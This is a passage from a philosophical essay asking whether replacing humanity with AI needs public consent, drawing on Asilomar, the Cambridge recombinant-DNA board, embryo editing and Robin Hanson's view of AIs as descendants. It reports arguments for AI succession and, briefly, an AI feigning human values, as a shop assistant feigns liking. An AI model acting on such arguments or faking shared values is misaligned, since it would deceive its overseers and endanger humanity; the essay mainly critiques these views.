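The physicists also had advantages that AI developers lack. Igniting the atmosphere would have been an accident that defeated the bomb's purpose, whereas some people want AI to replace humanity. The physicists could compare two rates that depended on fairly well-understood forces, using assumptions that overstated the danger. Nobody can yet calculate a safety factor for an AI system more capable than its makers. The families in New Mexico could campaign for eighty years because they were alive and could vote, but ignition would have left nobody to campaign.

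People may forgive the physicists only because the atmosphere was unharmed. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend gambles with other people's lives even if the road turns out to be empty. The Oak Ridge measurements and the Livermore study showed that the atmosphere had never been in danger, but Oppenheimer and Groves did not have them in 1945. Trinity should therefore be judged by the calculations made before it, and if those were inadequate, the test should be condemned despite its outcome.

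The nuclear arsenals that followed may be a better example for the defender than the test. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads without asking people in Brazil or Kenya, who might starve if smoke from a distant nuclear war ruined their harvests. Voters in some nuclear-armed countries could elect governments that promised to disarm, but people elsewhere had no such vote. Humanity has therefore lived for decades with an imposed risk of catastrophe, though it has not obviously accepted that risk. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states did not take part in the vote, and none has joined the treaty.

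## Genetic engineering: technologies held back until society was asked

The physicists who worked on the Trinity test decided among themselves how to handle the risk of igniting the atmosphere. About thirty years later, biologists began to worry that their experiments might irreversibly release something harmful. This time many biologists stopped them, and in one American city elected councillors decided whether the work could continue. People have tried several times to get something like collective consent for genetic engineering, though Barnett holds that collective consent is not practically achievable.

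### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and the biologist Bob Pollack called Berg to ask why he wanted to do this. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked it over with friends and dropped the experiment a few months later.

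Other laboratories were learning to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Typically they attached a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would hold back some worthwhile research.

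Nobody had the power to enforce the request. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that scientists universally observed it. That may be true of laboratories that published their work, but the Soviet Union already had a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA before the scientists met to discuss the pause.

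About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their agreement that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, it was enough to wear a lab coat and not eat at the bench. The most dangerous ones needed air locks, showers on the way out, and bacteria that researchers had shown could not grow outside the laboratory. A few experiments would have to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs. Precautions were to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more.

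The scientists had restrained their own research, but they had also kept control of the decision. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself. The activist group Science for the People, which sent no one, wrote to the meeting that such decisions needed public participation. Sydney Brenner, one of the organizers, later said most people read the letter and threw it away. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, ruled out discussion of biological weapons, although he thought the technique might be the most potent way yet to make them. *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with later calls to ban the editing of human embryos, quotes Berg's explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

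### The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The public debate happened anyway, over Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment in the federal guidelines that followed Asilomar. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) recounts that the university announced a public meeting in a local paper's classified advertisements in February 1976. The notice mentioned renovating space for research but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a weekly paper ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci.

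The city council held two crowded hearings. At the second, in July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a board to study the risk to residents.

Sullivan explained his choice of panel members in a City of Cambridge letter (1976). He thought that if he appointed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He believed scientists would be no better, because they disagreed about the hazards and nearly all of them had settled views. He therefore appointed nine residents, whom Cramer listed in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. They included the city's health commissioner, an infectious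 disease doctor, a nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a structural engineer and a businessman who had been mayor. Sullivan called them unbiased, but one member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, had ties to Science for the People.

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It worked somewhat like a jury, and researchers had to prove to it beyond reasonable doubt that their work was safe. It unanimously concluded that P3 research could go ahead with slightly stronger safeguards than the federal government required. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told the Crimson that the board had impressed them.

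In February 1977 the council put nearly all of the board's advice into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 experiments to use a specially weakened strain of bacteria. Laboratories had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to find out whether bacteria were surviving in their workers' guts. A new city committee would review every proposal. The council banned experiments that needed stricter containment than P3, and the health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules.

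Vellucci had said he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety. He proposed a complete ban and lost. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the ordinance, and filed an affidavit stating that he still opposed the research. He helped authorize the research without agreeing to it in any ordinary sense.

Another councillor, Barbara Ackermann, supported the research and doubted that the city could have prevented it. According to Dalton, she predicted that scientists who could not use their laboratories would carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. She was partly right, since some Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT or in New York while they waited for the university's laboratory, and the chemist Walter Gilbert took important experiments to a British military laboratory.

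But the rules did not drive the technology out of Cambridge. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its finance director preferred Cambridge to neighbouring cities because the political battle there was already over. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville, which had no rules, after alarmed residents filled a public meeting and the city considered a ban. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed similar regulations, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler argues that the regulations helped the industry by making its position predictable. They don't fully explain its success, since Biogen also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT.

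### Editing genes that children will inherit

Most gene therapies change cells in one patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable genome editing alters sperm, eggs or embryos, so a child is born with the change and can pass it on. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when biologists adapted CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place.

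In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. Its organizers stated that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. This went much further than Asilomar by making society's agreement a condition for proceeding. But the organizers did not specify how many people had to agree, in which countries, or who would decide that they had. In 2017 the American academies published a report with a long list of conditions for possible trials. They asked for continuing public participation but did not require consensus.

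The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos without waiting for society to be asked. In November 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The parents had signed consent forms that described the project as AIDS vaccine development. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025) reports that, after his release, he described the twins as healthy but declined to answer more detailed questions.

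He Jiankui's conviction shows that the restriction had force, at least in China, but the verdict came a year too late to protect the children. Under a voluntary pause, a single scientist can go ahead even if everyone else objects.

Most countries still ban heritable editing. In the United States, regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies (NPR, 2025). In 2025 three organizations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Meanwhile the techniques are getting better. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes experiments on human embryos with a newer method that often works better than the original CRISPR.

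Several American startups have been pursuing embryo editing. Undark (2026) names Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company is trying to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. Origin Genomics promises that an independent ethics board will oversee its research. But the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, says in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie hopes to get round the federal prohibition with state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. The headline of a Guardian profile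 by Kleeman (2026) quotes Tie as saying *'There is no way to stop this'*, which is much the same claim Ackermann made in 1977.

Others are still trying to ask society first. In 2024 South Africa published research guidelines with a section on heritable genome editing. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected that there had been too little consultation, and the national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting in Pretoria that began a wider consultation. That same month, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable international rules.

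### Bacteria that nobody has built yet

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues to give up a project at a much earlier stage, the creation of mirror-image bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Their proteins, for example, consist of left-handed building blocks. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check, depend on recognizing molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop it. In the worst case, it could spread through people, animals and plants worldwide.

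The scientists, some of whom had been working towards a mirror bacterium, thought that building one would take at least a decade. They wrote that nobody should make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not support the attempt. Many participants in a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 endorsed the call. When researchers met in Manchester that September, they largely agreed about the bacterium itself but disagreed about how far research towards it should go. A mirror-image ribosome, the machinery with which a cell makes proteins, could help chemists produce long-lasting drugs, but it would also be a step towards making a mirror bacterium.

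### Why everyone cannot have a veto

All these efforts fell far short of asking everyone at risk. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how unlikely a harm must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates someone's rights. He thought natural-rights theories had no clear answer. Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" (1986) gives the example of lighting a gas stove, which exposes the neighbours to a tiny risk of dying in an explosion. Hardly anyone thinks the cook needs their permission. But playing Russian roulette with a sleeping neighbour would be wrong even if the gun didn't go off, so some risks do require permission.

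Suppose a town of 100,000 people is considering whether to let ambulances run red lights. The change would save ten residents a year and kill one in a crash every ten years, so it would lower almost everybody's risk of an early death. If one resident in a thousand refuses, any of those 100 objectors can stop the plan under a unanimity rule. One cycles through the main junction every day, another distrusts the council's figures, and a third wants $10,000 for her agreement because she knows the plan needs it. Even in a village of 1,000, if each person had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, everyone would agree only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). An objector who blocks the town's plan for ten years prevents one death in a crash, but about a hundred people die whom the faster ambulances would have saved.

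The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in "Informed Consent Out of Context" (2006) that this is why the rules of medical consent don't carry over to public risks. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing the next patient from having it, but a resident who refuses the ambulance plan refuses it for the whole town.

Nozick considered letting people impose certain risks if they compensated anyone they harmed. This would work tolerably well for the ambulances, because the families of anyone killed could be compensated, but not for a mirror bacterium or an AI system that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compensate.

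### What can replace unanimous agreement

Elected representatives can authorize a change, as the Cambridge council did, and the British Parliament has authorized one that can be inherited. Some women carry faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and doctors can give their children healthy ones from a donor's egg. The donor's mitochondrial DNA can then pass down through daughters. After several years of public consultation, the House of Commons approved the technique by 382 votes to 128 in 2015, and ten years later doctors reported the first eight births in Britain. Those who voted against the technique still thought it was wrong, but they could not object that nobody had authorized it.

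Panels of citizens can study a question more closely than a legislature has time for, but their conclusions may depend on who sits on them. In 2022 a British jury of people with personal experience of genetic conditions voted by a large majority to ask the government to consider allowing embryo editing. They knew more than most people about what was at stake, and many had more to gain. A jury of disabled people who feared that editing would make society less willing to accommodate them might have voted differently. In Cambridge the panel only gave advice, and councillors accountable to voters made the decision.

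Many people think that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (Robert Goodin, 2007) argues that for many decisions this principle would mean including nearly everyone in the world. Nobody knows in advance whom a decision will affect, partly because that depends on what is decided, so a safe procedure would have to include everyone it might possibly affect. Since this is impractical, Goodin also considered limiting what smaller groups may do to outsiders. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, raised the same problem in 1976 when he asked why people were talking only about Cambridge: "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to calm the residents, but if he was right, the principle implies that Cambridge should not have decided alone.

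Hypothetical consent doesn't require asking anyone. In a 2003 article, Hansson proposed that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The ambulance plan probably passes, because the cyclist might have a heart attack one day. A gamble on AI is harder to judge this way because it could benefit some people and harm others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would add five years to everyone's life but had a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately. A man of 80 with 8 years left could then expect 11.7 years (0.9 × 13), but a child with 75 years left could expect only 72 (0.9 × 80). The man might sensibly agree and the child's parents might sensibly refuse, so nobody could infer one answer for both.

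Polls on superhuman AI provide evidence about what people want, but they do not give or refuse permission. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, an article on who is entitled to make decisions with automated systems, distinguish being entitled to power from being thought entitled to it. Enron's good reputation before its fraud came out, for example, did not make its conduct acceptable. Stone and Mittelstadt find that automated systems often fall short of a standard based on consent, because people can neither see how the systems work nor easily avoid them. They are more hopeful about democratic authorization, and think the right procedure depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome it is to ask.

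That suggests asking for more agreement when the danger is graver or harder to reverse, much as the scientists at Asilomar matched containment to risk. Many countries already let a simple majority pass an ordinary law but require a larger one to amend the constitution. The same reasoning can justify loosening a restriction. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that if biologists learn to undo heritable edits, the case for prohibiting them weakens. Demanding a larger majority brings back part of the veto problem, because a smaller minority can block a change that most people want. That would be foolish for red lights, but giving a large minority the power to say no seems much more reasonable for something that might kill everybody.

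### How much the impossibility argument proves

Barnett is right that nobody could get everyone on Earth to agree, but the consent objection doesn't depend on unanimity. Cambridge and the British Parliament each made binding decisions about a new technology before people went ahead with it, even though some of those involved still disagreed.

A defender can reply that these procedures were too narrow to confer much authority. Cambridge's board declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering beyond its remit and considered only the risk to public health. The 2015 summit appealed to a consensus that nobody had defined, so supporters and opponents of heritable editing could always disagree about whether it was near. None of these bodies spoke for humanity, since people in Lagos had no vote on what Harvard might release, and South Africa's consultation will not bind a company in New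 York. This is all true, so no existing procedure could authorize AI succession on behalf of everyone it would affect. That is a reason to build better procedures, or to leave the riskiest projects alone until they exist, as scientists proposed for mirror bacteria.

The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to the harm a delay could do. Cambridge delayed some experiments by about seven months, when recombinant DNA had no commercial products and researchers could do some of the work elsewhere. There is also little demand for mirror bacteria. If AI could cure common diseases, many people might die during a delay of the same length, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would have more reason to defy it than Harvard's biologists had. Those are reasons to make the procedure quick and its rules enforceable. Cambridge's board reached its verdict after only 100 hours of testimony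 and deliberation.

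## The replacement of each generation by the next

Children have always taken over from their parents without anyone formally deciding that they should. Everyone who was alive in 1850 is dead. None of them authorized the people who live now, and many would dislike today's values. An English vicar from 1850, for example, might disapprove of his church being converted into flats and his great-great-granddaughter living in one with a man she has not married.

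A defender of the precedent argument can cite generational replacement against the claim that AI succession is new because it would end the whole population it affects. The spread of farming ended some peoples, but old age and illness kill everyone alive within about a century, and hardly anyone thinks the young wrong the old by outliving them. If AIs would be humanity's descendants in whatever sense makes this acceptable, they might need no more permission to succeed humans than a daughter needs to outlive her mother.

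### Hanson's case that AI is an ordinary conflict between generations

Robin Hanson has developed this argument furthest. In a chapter of the 2013 anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned that humans would have nothing to offer machines that could outdo them at everything. Such machines might destroy humans and the things humans value unless specifically programmed to preserve those things. In his published reply, reproduced in the forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson quoted this warning but replaced the words for machines with "descendants", and he thought it made just as much sense.

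Hanson starts from three long trends: humanity's capabilities have grown, that growth has sped up in jumps from foraging to farming to industry, and values have changed too, faster when capabilities grew faster. Since people live at least as long as they used to, they now see more change in a lifetime. They also share the world with younger people who are more powerful than they are and who disagree with them about more things than in the past.

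Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases several debates in which Hanson gave rough estimates of how much economic growth has sped up. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers and about every 1,000 years a few centuries ago, and it now doubles about every 15 years. At those rates, over a 60-year life, the economy would grow by less than 0.02% for a forager, about 4% for a farmer, and sixteenfold for someone today.

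In his February 2026 essay *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that most worries about AI are worries about the future, which AI would only bring sooner. Descendants have always eventually been able to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and have changed their values even when their ancestors disapproved. Ancestors have still made great sacrifices for them. Hanson expects AIs, which he counts as literal descendants, to follow this pattern, and writes that preventing it "requires ancestors to acquire unprecedented powers over descendants".

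In the earlier reply, Hanson called people who seek such powers "value totalitarians". They would give up growth in capacity until they could be sure of controlling what their successors value, much as a political dictator may give up economic growth to keep control of a country. Every team designing AI would have to adopt the approved values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. Hanson doubted that this could work and feared the concentration of power it would require, but he accepted it as one of the options.

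Hanson has a point about power, but most of that power would be over people who are already alive. A woman who decides not to have a child exercises no power over the child. In an essay on Hanson's views, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties, has not brainwashed Sally. But stopping every AI laboratory on Earth would take a great deal of power over the people who work in them, and someone would need the authority to use it.

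### Whether the dead would approve of the living

Hanson's argument depends on value drift, the change in what people value from one generation to the next. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested to him that an average ancient Greek, once over the shock, would see much good in the modern world and on reflection endorse most of its values, including its rejection of slavery. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson answered by listing what the Greek would miss. People no longer worship his gods or honour their family lines. They defer less to their elders, talk back to authority and care more about romance than about devotion to family. Hanson added that arguments seldom change values; instead, the world changes and people mostly go along with it.

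Nobody can ask the Greek whether he would accept later values after reflection, but Carlsmith shows that the answer matters a great deal. If Aristotle would have come to agree that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. That gives people today a good reason to leave their successors room to improve on them, but not to accept changes that they would still find horrifying after any amount of reflection. If Hanson is right that much past drift was of this second kind, the Greeks lost things they had reason to protect, and it is hard to see why people today should accept similar losses.

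People today may be glad that the ancient Greeks did not permanently set everyone's values. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave her the values she has. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence.

Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with the idea that if human values would drift, even without AI, until the future seemed worthless to people today, then caring about the future would seem to require controlling future humans. Most parents would share his discomfort. They hope their grandchildren will be kind, but would not want a school to drill the children until they could no longer question what it taught.

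Value drift concerns what successors care about, which is separate from how they treat the people before them. The vicar's side lost the argument about marriage, but the people who won it let him live out his life. In the discussion of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a critic reduced Hanson's argument to the claim that people who cannot preserve their values should be fairly content with "being murdered by SquiggleBots in the next decade" (SquiggleBots being AIs with pointless goals). Someone else replied that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like and to keep many human features even after becoming very strange. That is a fair account of Hanson's view, but those human features would not make the killing any easier to defend.

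### What follows from being a descendant

Hanson means "descendant" literally. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he defined a person's "genes" as any parts of that person that code for her own behaviour and that of her descendants. By this definition, most human inheritance has been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now passing some of that inheritance, including laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, to AIs, which will tend to pass it on to the AIs they help build. Natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson calls it "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight AIs as if they were invading aliens.

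*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson confuses cultural inheritance with genetic inheritance. AIs can inherit human culture, but they will probably inherit no human DNA. People who resist replacement are therefore one lineage resisting competition from another, which is not a mistake in evolutionary terms. Evolutionary success also matters less than Hanson implies. Few couples who use contraception, for example, worry that natural selection does not favour them.

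In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defended his usage. He wrote that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things that it causes to exist, with or without DNA. He accepted some odd consequences, such as that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles count as descendants, though not very valuable ones. A computer virus she writes and the novels her own novel inspires also count.

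The forum post with Hanson's 2012 reply objects that people can call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus their child without having any reason to treat it like one. A contagious cancer in dogs is an even clearer example. Its cells all descend from one dog that lived thousands of years ago, and it has spread around the world. Vets treat the cancer without hesitation, even though it inherited that dog's DNA.

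Hanson does not think every descendant deserves indulgence. He thinks the most deserving are those that inherit more of a person's features, need her support more, do less harm to her other descendants and seem more likely to spread widely under many conditions. He expects advanced AIs to qualify easily. But a person's living children are also her descendants, and AIs could do them no greater harm than killing them. Hanson sees no reason to expect AIs to be able or inclined to kill everyone any time soon. The case for indulging AIs therefore depends on that forecast, and calling them descendants adds little to it.

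Hanson also compares AI with space travel. Someone might want to keep everybody on Earth for fear that the people who left would one day outnumber those who stayed, and perhaps kill them. Hanson thinks it makes no evolutionary sense to take Earth's side before anyone lives in space, since both groups would descend from the people here now. But a couple who somehow knew that their second child would kill their first would have an excellent reason not to have the second, even though it would be just as much theirs and, since it does not exist yet, is not a rival to the first.

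### Leaving the world to one's children

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2024 that fear of AI stems from the hope that technology will abolish death. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* (McKenzie, 2024) quotes the central thought: "Every generation dies, and bequeaths the world to posterity." A generation's heirs may be its children, "biological or otherwise", or its students. On this view, people who want to live forever and keep AI under control are refusing to give up the future to somebody else, which every earlier generation had to do.

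McKenzie replied that many people in the past believed in an afterlife and so did not expect to die for good. This misses the point, since a medieval farmer who expected to go to heaven still had to leave his fields to someone. McKenzie also finds writers such as Francis Bacon and Benjamin Franklin easy to relate to, and doubts that future humans will be so alien that replacing them with AIs would make no difference. That is some evidence against unlimited drift, though the old writers people still read are probably the ones who seem most familiar.

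McKenzie's most important objection is that earlier generations accepted their own deaths but would almost certainly have fought against the death of all humans, including their children. For example, a farmer in 1850 with a bad heart could face dying because her daughter would have the farm. If a doctor told her that her daughter would die too, but that a very capable stranger would look after the fields, she would find that news worse.

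The farmer's reaction also helps explain why the deaths of everyone alive in 1850 do not show that populations end all the time. "Population" can mean a particular set of individuals, all of whom will die, or a people that continues while its members change, as a choir can outlast its founders. The last foragers of Denmark would all have died within a century whatever the farmers did. Their grandparents had died too, but had left a people behind. Unlike ordinary generational change, which ends only sets of individuals, the two gravest grades of AI succession would end humanity as a people.

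A defender could cite falling birth rates as evidence that people care less about this than they claim. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the ways AI might go badly, gives South Korea's rate as 0.72 children per woman. If a steady population requires about 2.1, a group of 100 people would be followed by 34 in the next generation, then 12, then 4. But a couple in Seoul who stop at one child, perhaps because flats are expensive, have not decided that there should be no more Koreans. Like the students who used TikTok while wishing nobody had it, they have made a choice about their own lives, and the combined result of such choices may be one that few of them want.

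### Adopting AIs as offspring

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award and helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that people could regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as alien and be horrified. "It's our choice," he said, though he found it strange that anyone could choose something people feel so strongly about. Sutton is proud of AI. He sees it as the start of an age in which minds are designed by people or machines that understand how intelligence works, instead of coming from reproduction.

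Patel answered that kinship is not very reassuring, because the Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atomic bombs, and warned against feeling entitled to control the future because "we are here first". He thought people should work on their own goals and families, which they can control much better. But AIs that killed people would also take away their families and goals.

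If kinship with AIs is a choice, it needs consent. When a couple adopt a boy, for example, they become his parents because they agreed to and a court approved. They cannot make their neighbours his parents too, or leave him the neighbours' house. A developer may come to think of an AI system as her child, but that decision is about her own family and creates no obligation for the eight billion people who never made it. Sutton also says that change should be voluntary.

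### How children take over

Most parents choose to have children, or at least accept the chance of it. Their choice cannot be the only reason generational change is acceptable, because the young also replace childless people, who had no say in how many children others had. Upbringing matters more, because adults spend nearly twenty years teaching a child how to behave and can usually see whether it is working.

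According to Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson said in his debate with the researcher Katja Grace that adults press children to act as if they shared adult values until they really do. He said AIs will face the same pressure, because human-like values make them better products. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will value what humans value. An AI might learn to act as if it shared human values without holding them, just as a shop assistant might learn to smile at customers without liking them.

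Parents can also rely on their children having human bodies and feelings. Grace suggested that biology may keep human values within limits that don't apply to AIs. Hanson answered that anthropology mainly shows how widely human values vary. A commenter on his 2012 reply countered that generations have disagreed about which god to worship or which enemies to kill, but never about whether to turn the Earth and its occupants into computing hardware. Hanson dismisses such outcomes as cartoonish because he cannot imagine an environment in which evolution would favour them. He may be right about a universe turned into paperclips, but even AIs without exotic values could take the land and electricity people need to live, and competition could well favour those that did.

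The young also take over slowly. Suppose everyone can vote at 18 and dies at 80. About one voter in 62 is new each year, and newcomers need 31 years to become a majority. Meanwhile, older voters can argue with them and sometimes persuade them. Companies, however, could add AI workers as fast as they could build computers to run them. Hanson told Mowshowitz that people could keep adapting even if the economy doubled every year, a rate at which four years would bring as much growth as 60 years do now. Mowshowitz asked who those people were. According to Lantz, Hanson said he meant whoever dominated the economy. If AIs dominated it by then, they might adapt while humans did not.

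When the young win a conflict with the old, they rarely try to get rid of the old. Younger voters have helped change the laws on divorce and gay marriage, but older people have kept their homes and pensions. Most young people are fond of their grandparents. They also expect to be old themselves, and a woman who votes at 30 to abolish pensions will not have one at 70. This self-interest does not apply to AIs, which will never become elderly humans.

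A defender could answer that every AI will eventually face newer, more capable AIs, and may therefore want laws that protect the outdated. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that AIs need not unite against humans, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else. Both points make a war between humans and AIs less likely. But laws that protect outdated AIs might not extend to humans, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the law will keep protecting humans once AIs have most of the hard power.

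### What kinship would require

Some of these differences could shrink if AIs turned out to be conscious, were raised on human culture, and took over work and government across a century instead of a decade. A future full of such beings might be well worth having. *Varieties of Doom* guesses that a successor species with a human-like temperament, trained on human culture, would realize about 70% of the future's potential value even if it wiped humanity out. Yet the same essay calls deliberately engineering that outcome an atrocity and a betrayal of humanity. These judgments are consistent, because an outcome can have value even if it was wrong to bring it about.

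People might never find out whether the AIs were conscious. *AI is Acceleration* concedes that there is almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. Hanson suggested to Grace that customers who cared about consciousness would buy AIs that seemed conscious, and that the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious might be to make it conscious. But an AI trained on millions of human accounts of grief could probably describe grief convincingly without feeling any. Grace thought some customers might prefer AIs that felt nothing.

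A slow introduction would be more clearly useful. Shopkeepers who want to hand the shop over to their daughter may have her serve on Saturdays for a few years, then do the accounts, before giving her the keys when they retire. If she steals from the till, they can change their minds. A century would allow the same kind of trial with AIs, provided that people could still take power back for most of it.

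People who take something by force have not inherited it, even if they are closely related to its owners. The Māori who conquered the Moriori shared Polynesian ancestors with them. For AIs to succeed humans as children succeed their parents, humans would have to have brought the AIs up, known them long enough to trust them and agreed to share the world with them. The AIs would also have to care what happened to humans and leave them a secure place to live.

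A couple might raise a conscious AI alongside their daughter. If after twenty years it shared the family's jokes and grieved with them when the grandmother died, the couple might reasonably leave it half of their house. That would not entitle it to the daughter's half, or to evict the couple while they were alive. If enough people had ties like these, the ties could justify humans in gradually giving AIs a large share of power, perhaps eventually most of it. They could justify letting humanity die out peacefully only if people had stopped wanting children for reasons of their own, and they could never justify killing anyone.

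## AI succession as a decision that identifiable people are making now

Nobody decided that each generation should replace the last, or that farmers should replace foragers. AI companies, however, have boards, budgets and hiring plans, and the people who run them discuss in public what superhuman AI might do to humanity. The proposed difference between AI succession and earlier changes has three parts:

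1. People have described the outcome before it happens.
2. Some of them are helping to bring it about and could act otherwise.
3. There is still time to ask the public.

Most earlier changes lacked at least one of these features. The first farmers could not have predicted that farming would lead to landlords and measles. The officials who opened the internet to business in the 1990s could have polled the public, but nobody could have foreseen TikTok well enough to ask about it. The physicists at the Trinity test could describe the risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they could have refused to continue, but they couldn't consult the public because the project was a military secret.

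In a few earlier changes, the people deciding also knew what they intended, could have chosen not to do it, and could have heard from those affected first. The men who invaded the Chatham Islands in 1835 knew what they meant to do, could have stayed away, and could have waited to hear what the Moriori council had decided. Parliament heard the stocking knitters' terms before rejecting them. AI succession is therefore not unique in these respects, but people now blame the deciders in those earlier cases for ignoring those affected.

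### People who seek succession and people who expect it

*The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a New York symposium organized by Dan Faggella, who researches the AI market. It was about a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When one guest suggested that AI could remain a tool, Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", so he evidently knew that most people elsewhere agreed with the guest.

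Others expect humans to lose power but do not want this to happen. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to rule people permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he saw no alternative to its rule once it existed. He still thought this much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo found him resigned, as if someone else had already settled the question.

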